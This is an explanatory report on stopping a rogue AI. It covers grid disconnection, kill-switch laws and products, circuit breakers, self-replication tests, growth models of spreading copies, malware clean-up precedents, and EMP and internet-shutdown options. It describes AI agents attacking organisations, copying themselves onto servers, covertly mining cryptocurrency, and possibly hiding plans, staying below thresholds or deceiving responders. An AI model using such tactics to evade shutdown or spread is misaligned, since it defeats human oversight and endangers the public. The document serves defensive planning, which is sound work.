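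Nobody ordered these disconnections. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that in 2024 the data centres switched to their backup systems in response to the disturbance because their equipment is sensitive to voltage. The events show that data centres can leave the grid without shutting down, but they don't show how long the centres could keep running if a utility kept them disconnected.

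Backup generators can outlast a short emergency. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes a small off-grid data centre in Virginia that turned to diesel generators when its gas turbines went down for 24 hours. It also cites a count of 12 projects, with 10.6 GW of announced capacity, that plan to use on-site power as their main supply. A utility would have little or nothing to disconnect at such a site, though a gas company might be able to close a pipeline.

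Police could enter the building and switch off the generators, but once inside they could also switch off the computers and would not need the utility. Grid disconnection is therefore a weak backstop, because it adds little unless somebody can also control the site.

Disconnecting many sites at once could also disturb the grid. In July 2026, according to the American Public Power Association, the first 2,970 MW of load to disconnect raised the voltage, which set off further disconnections. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, so the problem looks manageable for planned shutdowns of a few sites. A sudden shutdown across a region would be harder to manage.

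### What US law allows

Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic way to force a shutdown if the companies involved won't act voluntarily, because neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a site whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away.

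The US government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has used them for purposes other than shutting down AI systems. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used powers meant for war and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. A federal order in October 2026 came closer to what a shutdown would need. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that the order allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to use backup power if necessary. But the order was meant to prevent blackouts, and a data centre that followed such a direction would keep running on backup power.

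Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring new data centres and other very large electricity users to be able to cut their demand when the grid runs short. Equipment installed for that purpose might also help shut down a rogue AI. But the law ties the equipment's use to electricity shortages, so a rogue AI alone would not be legal grounds for using it.

A court could order a disconnection, but in the example the firm could, in good faith, produce false logs showing that its agent had done nothing wrong. Investigators would need records from the victims to contradict the logs, and these could take days to collect. Heatmap notes that the agent might copy itself elsewhere while the case was in progress.

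Colgan and colleagues accept that people might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. They are concerned about less extreme cases, where a utility's lawyers would probably want to know which law the utility was acting under. For example, an agent that attacks a few hundred organisations could do great damage without appearing to threaten civilisation.

### What an AI system needs to survive

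The upper half of the ladder targets the agent's software and accounts, and the lower half targets five things it physically depends on. Gruetzemacher calls these survival dependencies and lists them roughly by how much collateral damage shutting them down might cause, from data centres to power. An AI operating worldwide would need all five, but some of them alone would be enough for it to survive in one place.

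The agent in the leased data centre needs only the building, its network and its power, because humans do the manufacturing and repairs. Robots and factories would matter to a system that had to maintain itself without people, but disabling them would not stop this one.

Colgan and colleagues rank a power cut as the last resort on the Brown ladder, which compares the options for stopping one system. Gruetzemacher's classes of containment compare the damage to society instead, so a power cut that affects no more than a single data centre belongs to his mildest class. He expects the damage to jump once an incident spreads beyond one data centre, because it is then unlikely to involve only two or three.

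The list omits money, although the agent in the example depends on it. The firm rents the hardware, and the agent uses the firm's billing account to create credentials. Banks could freeze the firm's accounts and block the fake consulting fees, which would harm far fewer bystanders than cutting power. This would be slow, because hardware providers rarely cut off a customer on the first day of a missed payment. An agent might also earn money without a bank. Fortune reported in March 2026 that a Chinese AI agent had diverted computing power to secretly mine cryptocurrency.

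### Circuit breakers and escalation

The best way to cut these dependencies varies with whether anything is resisting the shutdown. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, which can be as simple as a limit on how many decisions a company's agents make each minute, or a requirement for a person's approval at certain points.

An adversary adapts, so the same pause might only give it time to prepare. Gruetzemacher instead recommends deliberate escalation, in which more senior officials authorise each successive step. This is based on the escalation ladder of nuclear strategy, but its purpose is to keep the response proportionate rather than to signal resolve.

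A serious drawback of step-by-step escalation is that an AI that is watching can learn from the first revoked password that somebody has found it, and it may have hours to prepare before the next step. Preparing several steps quietly and carrying them out together would often be better. In the example, the data centre could disconnect the machines at the moment the victims revoked the agent's credentials. AISI did something similar in July when it ended every test before it knew how far the problem went. Graduated authority still makes sense for measures that harm the public, but it doesn't justify using harmless measures one at a time.

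Gruetzemacher compares circuit breakers to stock-market halts and to the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors. US exchanges pause all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% they close until the next day. The halts work because everyone can see the index, the exchanges control trading, and a pause gives people time to think. Nobody has an equivalent index for AI systems. A company could measure its agents' spending or how quickly they launch other agents, but these measurements might be the same on a busy day as on a dangerous one.

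Market halts can also backfire when participants anticipate the threshold. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016, and it was triggered twice in four trading days. China then suspended it, partly because traders had rushed to sell before trading stopped. A rogue AI that knew the threshold could stay just below it, or do as much as possible before reaching it.

In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the power fails, the rods drop and stop the chain reaction. In a data centre, by contrast, batteries and generators keep everything running when grid power fails. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers for AI to work more like the reactor, so that the system disconnects if something compromises the breaker itself. Engineers would have to build that in, because the industry has spent decades making data centres hard to turn off.

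Shutting down an AI that helps run a hospital or a railway could leave people in danger unless something else takes over its work. Nuclear reactors pose a similar problem because they stay hot after they shut down. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors stopped automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling and three cores melted.

The analogies support automatic breakers inside a company, where a false alarm may waste only a few hours, but give much less support to automatic shutdowns of public infrastructure. Gruetzemacher mostly rules these out because of the harm from false alarms, but accepts that breakers with extreme thresholds could help if an incident had left people unable to order a shutdown.

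### The kill switches of 2026

The attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 gave these ideas political support. Donald Trump said people would "always have something to stop them". Axios points out that there is no actual red button, because powerful systems run on many computers. Companies are instead building layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their resources.

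OpenAI wants to move from its 30-minute rule for pausing work after a serious alert to "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Salesforce's MuleSoft has developed a product called Agent Kill Switch, which can stop anything from a single request to a whole company's account and blocks the credentials an agent needs. MuleSoft says a shutdown order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this may apply only to credentials MuleSoft manages, not to those the agent has stolen or created elsewhere.

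In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid operating licence. Unlike a power cut, an expired licence would stop a chip that was running on a diesel generator, and it would work even if nobody knew where the chip was. But manufacturers would need to harden the existing technology against tampering, and countries with access to AI chips would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips required a licence. Older chips would still work without one.

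US lawmakers Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. According to the German broadcaster DW, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model when it has lost control. An op-ed from Lieu's office describes the summer's incidents as "warning shots". *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two more bills, from September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for controlling agents, and Tom Kean Jr's AI Emergency Button Act is intended to keep humans in control of complex systems.

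| Measure | Status | Who would act | Main gap in the leased data centre example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | In use | OpenAI's staff | Covers only OpenAI's own activities |
| Agent Kill Switch | Product | The company using the agent | The agent has credentials nobody knows about |
| Chip licences | Proposal | Whoever issues the licences | Existing chips would not need one |
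| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Homeland Security and the company it orders | The developer has no control over the agent |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Bill | NIST | Standards alone don't stop a running agent |

Colgan and colleagues find that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. In their example, an order to the developer would achieve nothing, but an order to the firm that runs the agent might work if the law covered that firm and the agent had not locked it out. A useful bill would also cover data centres and network companies, and protect them from lawsuits when they obey an order that turns out to be mistaken.

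The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets the people overseeing them bring them to a safe halt, once the rules for those systems apply. The European Commission can also ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. These powers suit a system that its developer still controls. A recall would not by itself stop a copy on somebody else's hardware, and neither provision lets an official cut off a data centre in an emergency.

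Campaigners in Britain have called for a kill switch. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* bases much of its case on a letter in which the heads of leading AI companies acknowledged that AI carries a risk of extinction.

### Abuse, attack and cost

A government with a kill switch might use it against a company it dislikes, or threaten to. The coal-plant orders described by Klass and Owen show that a president can stretch emergency powers well beyond their original purpose. A law could reduce this danger by making each order expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. The court hearing would then come after the shutdown, when delay no longer helps the AI. A few days offline could still ruin a small company, so the law would need to provide compensation for mistaken orders.

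Splitting the authority to shut a system down among several officials would also help. Suppose three officials hold keys, each is reachable 90% of the time, and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt or deceived. If any two keys are enough, a shutdown is possible 97% of the time, compared with 90% for a single official. The chance that at least two officials misuse their keys is about 0.03%. Requiring all three keys would reduce availability to 73%. These figures assume that the officials fail independently, but an AI or politician who could persuade one of them might also persuade another.

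The switch could itself come under attack. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes the kind of scenario behind the AI Kill Switch Act, in which an AI has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. It objects that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. A remote switch would certainly attract hackers, and the more systems it controlled, the more damage they could do.

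A physical switch inside the building avoids most of this danger, since an attacker would have to reach each site and no password could disable it. It takes longer to use, but that matters less when responders already know the location. Chip licences could stop hardware anywhere, but an attacker who blocked the licensing service could shut down every chip that depended on it. The principle that a broken switch should turn the system off makes this attack easier, so the principle suits experiments and commercial agents better than AI systems that people depend on for their safety.

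The more common reason for leaving a switch unused may be the disruption it would cause. McEachran warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. Shutting down a widely used model would affect every business built on it, including some hospitals, and officials would know this when deciding. Switches that can stop a single agent or cut off a single customer are therefore easier to use. The agent in the leased data centre is an easy case because shutting it down would affect hardly anyone but the firm.

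A more fundamental objection is that a capable AI would escape before anybody tried to shut it down. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans until people could no longer respond, and might already be running elsewhere by the time its operators noticed. Colgan and colleagues agree that a shutdown is unlikely to work if the system can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote their plans in plain view, so not every dangerous system will hide its intentions.

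Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a copy could leave the data centre in about 13 minutes, before even AISI's one-hour response was complete. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic from those machines to 100 megabits per second, the same copy would take 22 hours. That would give responders most of a day to find the right people and cut the connection, though the limit might slow some legitimate work and would not stop the agent from attacking anyone.

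## Removing copies that have spread to many machines

Cutting the power to one data centre achieves little if a rogue AI has already copied itself elsewhere. Responders then have to find and remove every copy, on machines that belong to many people, while the remaining copies may be making more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, notes that nobody has the authority to enforce a shutdown across all those machines.

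### What a copy needs

To make a working copy of itself, a system needs its weights, a machine that can run them, and either the money to rent that machine or stolen access to it. The copy then has to avoid notice for long enough to be useful. Defenders can interfere with each of these requirements.

The weights of a closed model are easiest to protect while they are still on the developer's servers, where an unusual transfer can trigger an alert. Public weights can't be protected this way. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Palisade Research in which some agents downloaded a public model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the machine they were on, though nobody had suggested this. A hosting site could suspend downloads of a model during an incident, which would slow the spread of copies that rely on the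 site, but not of those that transfer their own weights from machine to machine.

Suitable hardware is scarcer. The largest model that copied itself in Palisade's tests took up about 119 GB and ran on two data-centre chips. Few servers reachable from the internet have such chips, so securing those servers matters more than securing most other machines. This scarcity will help defenders less as smaller models improve.

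*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that organisations limit how many agents may run on their accounts and how much those agents may spend in total. These limits stop an agent that copies itself on its owner's accounts, but not one that has moved to stolen accounts, which stay open until the account holders or the cloud companies close them.

A new copy also leaves traces. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual use of graphics chips, new programs that serve a model, and network scanning. These would be far more suspicious at a dental practice than at a company that works with AI, where all of them are routine.

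### METR's threat model

Developers were already treating self-copying as a warning sign before 2024. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each listed the abilities involved, chiefly acquiring resources, replicating and self-improving. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) was the first detailed account of how a population of copies might arise and survive.

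In METR's scenario, a model's weights get out through theft or public release, and some copies end up running with nobody in charge. These copies make money, for example through email fraud, and spend it on compute to run more copies. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. After talking to experts, it also judged that agents skilled with known anonymity tools could probably hide most of a scattered network of computing clusters from authorities trying to shut them down.

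That judgement depends on the agents being good at hiding, which the agents of summer 2026 were not. Even if the judgement is correct, defenders could still succeed, because a population that is mostly hidden at any given moment can shrink if defenders find copies faster than the copies multiply.

### How well AI models copy themselves in tests

RepliBench, published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, splits replication into four parts: obtaining weights, obtaining compute, installing a copy on that compute, and keeping it running there. The tasks include passing the identity checks required for financial services and buying computing time from a cloud company. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%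 of the time. They did best at getting money and compute, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running.

RepliBench tests these skills separately, in simplified settings, so a model with a high score might still be unable to do everything in sequence without being caught. AISI thought in December 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

In tests Palisade published in May 2026, an agent had to break into a web server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and get the copy to answer requests, all in a single run. Among the models with public weights, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%) and the larger Qwen3.5-122B in nine of 47 (19%), not counting runs in which the model refused. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models installed Qwen's weights because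 they had no access to their own.

The copies could also copy themselves to other machines. In one run, researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It spread through machines in the US and Finland to one in India in two hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help. The researchers then ended the run.

Breaking in was often easier than copying. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64% of runs but produced a working copy in only 19%, which fits AISI's finding about the later stages. Defenders may therefore have a useful opportunity to intervene between the break-in and the new copy's first reply, when a very large file has to cross the network. The drop between break-in and working copy was much smaller for Opus 4.6, so this opportunity may not last.

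The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and no defensive software, and the instructions included its address. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle.

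*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring how a population spreads. The researchers built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, which used a public model to devise a different attack for each target. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 vulnerable machines. After seven days it had copied itself to 20.4 machines on average. Starting from one copy, that means doubling every 1.6 days.

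The worm read published security warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Owners would therefore have less time to install a fix once a flaw is announced. But the researchers deliberately did not teach the worm to hide, and standard defences still apply. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists four ways to stop the worm spreading: dividing networks into segments, revoking credentials, isolating machines and patching.

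Most of the infected machines in that experiment were also too weak to run the model, so they sent their requests to infected machines with graphics chips. Removing one of those stronger machines could disable the copies on several weaker ones, at least until they found another host. Responders with limited time should therefore remove the stronger machines first.

The newest tests depend less on powerful hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments with cheap connected devices such as Android TV boxes. The agent in the main test was GLM-5.2, the public model that Hugging Face had used to investigate its own break-in. It had to install a much smaller model on eight machines in an isolated network. *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the agent reached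 all eight machines in four of five runs and seven in the other.

Anthropic had removed some security steps from these tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). GLM-5.2 also did the difficult work, so its success doesn't show that the small model could have kept spreading by itself. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Such models would match GLM-5.2 on the test by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

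AI copies spread across household devices might be extremely hard to remove, because there would be no central point to shut off, but they would run so slowly that they might not be able to do very much. The researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second. At that rate, a task that needed 100,000 tokens would take three days. The Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked devices, had more than two million machines at its peak. According to 华尔街见闻, an AI that took over that many could run about 133,000 copies, but their combined output would equal that of only about 40 data-centre chips.

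*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. It covers systems only up to mid-2025. The 2026 tests leave little doubt that models can copy themselves onto weakly defended machines, but they provide less evidence about well-defended ones.

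They also measure only the ability to spread, because in each case somebody had told the model to do so. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. However, Air and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. A test design in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds an automated opponent that keeps scaling down the services the agent has deployed. More tests like that would be valuable, because in a real response defenders would be removing copies while the AI made more.

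### The race between copying and removal

A simple model from population biology describes this race:

N(t) = N₀ exp((b − d)t)

Here N₀ is the number of copies at the start, t is time in days, b is the rate at which each copy makes new ones, and d is the rate at which defenders remove copies. The population grows exponentially if b is larger than d and shrinks if d is larger.

Suppose copies double every two days, which is slightly slower than in Guan and colleagues' experiment. Then b is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35, and the population grows by 41% a day if nobody interferes. To hold it steady, defenders must remove about 29% of copies every day, since 1.41 × 0.71 is about 1.

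The longer removal is delayed, the more copies there are to remove. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If responders need another day to organise, and the copies double every two days, there will be about 45 times as many (2^5.5) after those 11 days. A hundred copies would have become about 4,500.

| Share of copies removed each day | What happens to the population | Time to get from 4,500 copies to one |
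| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Doubles every 2.9 days | Never |
| 29% | Stays the same | Never |
| 40% | Halves every 4.2 days | 51 days |
| 50% | Halves every 2 days | 24 days |
| 70% | Halves in under a day | 10 days |

A slightly higher removal rate therefore makes a large difference near the break-even point. Raising the rate from 29% to 40% turns a permanent problem into one that lasts seven weeks.

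The model assumes that copies never run out of machines. A population that doubled every hour, roughly the time one copy took in Palisade's tests, would pass four billion in 32 hours, but it would run out of machines it could break into long before then. If there are K suitable machines and growth slows as they fill up, the population settles at K(1 − d/b). With a million machines and removal at half the rate of copying, about 500,000 copies would remain. Patching vulnerable machines lowers K, so it limits the population even when nobody can find the copies.

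It also assumes that defenders always remove the same share of copies, however many there are, but response teams are more likely to have a fixed capacity. If they can clean 500 machines a day, they can contain at most about 1,200 copies, because a larger population adds more than 500 a day. If 100 copies start spreading and the teams begin work after seven days, they face about 1,130 copies and can slowly reduce that number. A day later they would face 1,600, and the number would keep growing unless the teams could expand faster than the population does.

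Both sides also learn, so b and d change over time. Defenders who examine one copy may find a trace that identifies thousands of others, which automated tools can then remove far faster than people could. The copies may improve too. In Anthropic's experiments, passing debugging notes from one generation to the next raised the rate of successful installation from 45% to as much as 84%.

The most dangerous copies to miss are dormant ones. Weights that are stored but not running produce no suspicious traffic and use no graphics chips. The system could survive even if the number of active copies fell to zero.

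### Neutralisation and the danger of stopping early

Gruetzemacher wants containment to stay in place until neutralisation is complete, partly because of dormant copies. He warns that lifting it early "essentially resets the clock". A system that returned might also have learned from its first attempt.

In the growth model, the number of copies doubles every two days. If responders remove 99.9% of the copies, lift containment and change nothing else, the population returns to its old size in about 20 days. If they remove 99.99%, it takes about 27 days. Each tenfold reduction in missed copies adds less than a week, so finding nearly every copy is not enough.

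The time gained through containment is more useful if responders use it to make a second outbreak slower than the first. They can patch the flaws that the system exploited, cancel the credentials it stole and record what its copies look like. They could also restore networks one region at a time, with decoys in place, so that they could detect a surviving copy while it could reach only a small part of the network. A copy might wait until everything was back to normal, but this would fail if even one other copy acted early and exposed the rest.

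Gruetzemacher suggests that systems should restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, and that AI data centres may need one designed for this purpose. Restarting this way could be most of what is needed to remove the copies after an accidental incident, but an adversarial system can resist. If it is still running in confinement, it may try to deceive or persuade the people removing it, so they should use methods that don't depend on its cooperation or on what it tells them about where the other copies are.

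He also thinks AI tools that hunt for copies suit neutralisation better than containment, which is more urgent. The surest method he describes is to leave some containment in place indefinitely, or to replace the network and computing equipment. Power could return while networks and consumer devices stayed disconnected. He doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival. The AI would probably stay quiet, and after some weeks without an attack, people would badly want to reconnect.

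The pressure to reconnect may be the hardest part of neutralisation to plan for. Responders can't prove that no copies remain, and every day of disconnection does visible harm. Before an incident, officials could set the conditions for reconnecting, such as a fixed number of days without a new detection in areas already back online.

### What malware clean-ups show

Nobody has yet had to remove a population of rogue AIs, but security teams have spent decades removing ordinary malware. Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers from November 2008, is a well-studied case. It infected millions of machines even though Microsoft had released a fix, a month before the worm appeared, for the flaw it first exploited.

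Infected machines looked for instructions at web addresses that the worm generated each day. In 2009, a coalition of companies and researchers worked out those addresses in advance and registered or blocked them, which largely cut the worm off from its creators. The machines stayed infected, so in Gruetzemacher's terms the worm was contained but not neutralised.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten measured the clean-up in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015). Six years after the coalition took over the addresses, nearly a million machines still had the worm. Assuming a peak anywhere between 5 million and 15 million, the number of infected machines fell by only about 0.1% a day. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had no visible effect, and the worm disappeared more slowly than people replaced their Windows XP computers.

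A rogue AI that doubled every two days would require a removal rate hundreds of times higher. The comparison is somewhat unfair to defenders, because the 0.1% is net of new infections and few people felt any urgency about a worm whose creators had abandoned it. Internet providers might disconnect infected customers in an emergency, which they had little reason to do for Conficker. A model's weights are also far larger than a worm and should be easier to find. But Conficker was easier to counter in other respects, because its code was fixed and widely studied, and it could not devise new ways to evade defenders.

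The removal of Emotet, malware that criminals used to break into companies, went much faster. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers that controlled it. US authorities put the number of infected computers at more than 1.6 million over the previous ten months. The police used Emotet's own update system to send those machines a program that would remove the malware on 25 April. The clean-up took three months, and owners didn't have to do anything.

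But by November 2021 Emotet was back. The police had removed the malware without catching everyone who could rebuild it. A rogue AI would not need people to rebuild it, because a single surviving copy could do that itself.

Responders could remove Emotet quickly because it had central servers, but independent AI copies might have no equivalent. Responders would then need somebody else's update system, such as those Microsoft, Google and Apple use to change software on hundreds of millions of devices. Those companies could probably remove a known set of weights within days from machines that accept their updates. The cheap TV boxes in Anthropic's experiments often get no updates, so the only options may be for internet providers to block them or for owners to throw them away.

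## Measures with worldwide reach: electromagnetic pulse, internet shutdown and AI that hunts AI

If copies of a rogue AI were spreading faster than responders could remove them, a government might consider acting against every machine at once. Vermeer's November 2025 paper for RAND examines three ways to do this: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing AI tools to fight the rogue one. He said in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", and he wanted to know whether anyone could carry them out.

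The paper assumes an AI that has spread worldwide, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer chose measures that might work globally and that the United States could take alone at short notice. He therefore left out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI and local measures such as cutting power to data centres, although he thinks these would probably be critical to an overall strategy. He also left out high-powered microwave weapons and strikes on power stations or computing sites, because they would be hard to use globally.

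No AI has put anyone in this position yet. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* points out that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did not copy their weights or look for replacement hardware, so someone could ultimately have unplugged the computers. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) reports on a paper predicting that the next big danger will come from agents that never stop.

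### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion in space can send a powerful electromagnetic pulse to the ground, where wires and circuits pick it up like antennas. The pulse has three parts. E1 is very fast and intense, E2 resembles lightning, and E3 is slower and can damage power lines and the equipment connected to them. Vermeer focuses on E1 because it does the most damage to electronics.

E1 peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, and a bigger bomb hardly increases that. A conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts (50,000 × 0.01), which could permanently damage the small components connected to it, and longer cables would pick up more.

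Buildings block much of the pulse. Metal siding without windows reduces the field tenfold, so the same conductor would pick up only 50 volts. Masonry and concrete block less, but still a significant amount. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which helps against E1. Vermeer suspects that the materials and design of large computing facilities shield them especially well. A pulse might therefore do more harm to household devices and the power grid than to the machines best able to run a capable AI.

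In the Starfish Prime test of 1962, the US set off a 1.45-megaton bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, and the pulse knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii. According to Vox, the effects would be far more dramatic today because people depend much more on electronics. But streetlights and telephones are connected to long cables, so the test provides little evidence of how a pulse would affect servers inside a building.

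The height of the explosion is also a compromise, because higher explosions reach a larger area but produce a weaker field. The strongest fields generally require a height of less than 100 km. An explosion at that height could affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would get less than half the peak field strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea, would get more than three-quarters of the peak.

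From this, Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. If each explosion covers 100,000 square kilometres, it would take about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land, which totals about 150 million square kilometres, and about 1,500 to cover all of it. The New START treaty of 2010 set a similar limit for the US of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

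The explosions would have to be spaced out, because each one ionises the atmosphere, which must recover before the next can produce a full pulse. Nobody knows how long that takes. The damage also depends partly on whether a device is switched on, so an AI that detected the first explosions could switch off some of its machines elsewhere before the next ones and restart them later.

### Four conditions for using a pulse

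Vermeer thinks a pulse would make sense only if four things were true, and that they are very unlikely to be true together.

The pulse must do enough damage to the electronics the AI needs. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out in advance whether it would, because differences in shielding, wiring and design make the result unpredictable without a real explosion. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in space, so a government would probably be using an untested weapon.

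Using a pulse also requires enough suitable warheads and missiles. Vermeer assumes there would be enough for a short list of targets, such as all of one country's data centres. But if responders have a list of the buildings, they could cut the power to them instead, with much less damage to everything else. A pulse is most useful when nobody knows where the AI is, but that is also when it requires the most warheads.

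The third condition is that the pulse damages the AI more than it damages people's ability to fight back. People would lose much of their power supply and communications, while the AI might survive in shielded robots or restore itself from backups. An AI that expected to survive might try to trick a government into using the pulse.

Finally, other nuclear powers must not respond with their own weapons. The US would be using nuclear weapons to cripple other countries' infrastructure, and without communication beforehand this would look like the start of a nuclear war. A Russian intercontinental missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the US, and a US missile would take about as long to reach Russia. Russian leaders would have to decide within that time whether the approaching warheads were aimed at their country or at an AI. A telephone call might help, but they would have good reason to suspect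 that the AI was impersonating the caller.

If each of the first three conditions independently had an 80% chance of being true, a pulse would have about a 51% chance of working (0.8³). If the fourth proved false, the pulse could start a nuclear war and leave the AI running. That makes a pulse hard to justify even against an AI that might kill everyone, unless the other nuclear powers have agreed to it. Vermeer says only that a pulse "may not be a viable technical option".

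### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop a rogue AI from copying itself to new machines and its existing copies from working together. It could target the routes between networks, the domain name system, and the physical connections.

The internet consists of many separate networks, which use the border gateway protocol (BGP) to share information about which addresses they can reach. The largest, known as Tier 1 providers, form its backbone. If they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of them are probably outside the US, no official list exists, and automatic systems might reverse such an unusual change. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks that it controlled.

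A more secure version of the protocol, BGPSec, would make routing easier to shut down. It uses cryptographic certificates that depend on five regional registries, so anyone who controlled the registries could make other networks reject valid routes. But few networks use it. In an unrepresentative 2022 survey, only 15% of participants had reviewed or tested a trial version. If BGPSec spreads, it will protect the internet from ordinary hijackers but also give governments, and perhaps a rogue AI, a more central point to attack.

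The domain name system (DNS) translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are in the US, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore considers DNS the easier system to shut down. However, other servers store recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. The AI could save the addresses it needed in that time, if it had not already. Vermeer calls DNS "a solution to a human problem", and shutting it down would probably hurt the responders more than the AI.

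The internet has more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points, the buildings where networks connect to each other. Traffic is concentrated in a few exchanges, in cities such as Frankfurt, London and São Paulo. According to one estimate, 50–70% of all internet traffic in 2016 went through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But large content companies have private connections, and satellites would still work. A complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it physically impossible in the time available.

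| Target | Who controls it | Why some traffic would get through | What else would fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routes (BGP) | Tier 1 providers, mostly outside the US | Smaller networks and private links can form new routes | Almost everything that connects one network to another, including card payments and cloud services |
| Names (DNS) | 12 organisations, nine of them in the US | Stored answers and numerical addresses still work | Websites, email and many software updates, mostly after about a day |
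| Cables and exchanges | Hundreds of companies in many countries | Private cables, satellites and connections within countries | International banking and services hosted abroad; some regions could lose all contact |

A partial shutdown that slowed the internet would hinder copying far more than coordination. Sending the 119 GB model from the Palisade tests takes under three hours at 100 megabits per second, but 11 days at one megabit per second. A detailed message of 10 kilobytes takes less than a tenth of a second even at the slower speed. Slower internet would not prevent the AI from spreading within a building or over a company's internal network.

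Vermeer emphasises that none of these methods would remove the AI. People would have to find and delete the copies while the internet was down, so they would have to organise the work without it.

### Shutdowns by governments and by accident

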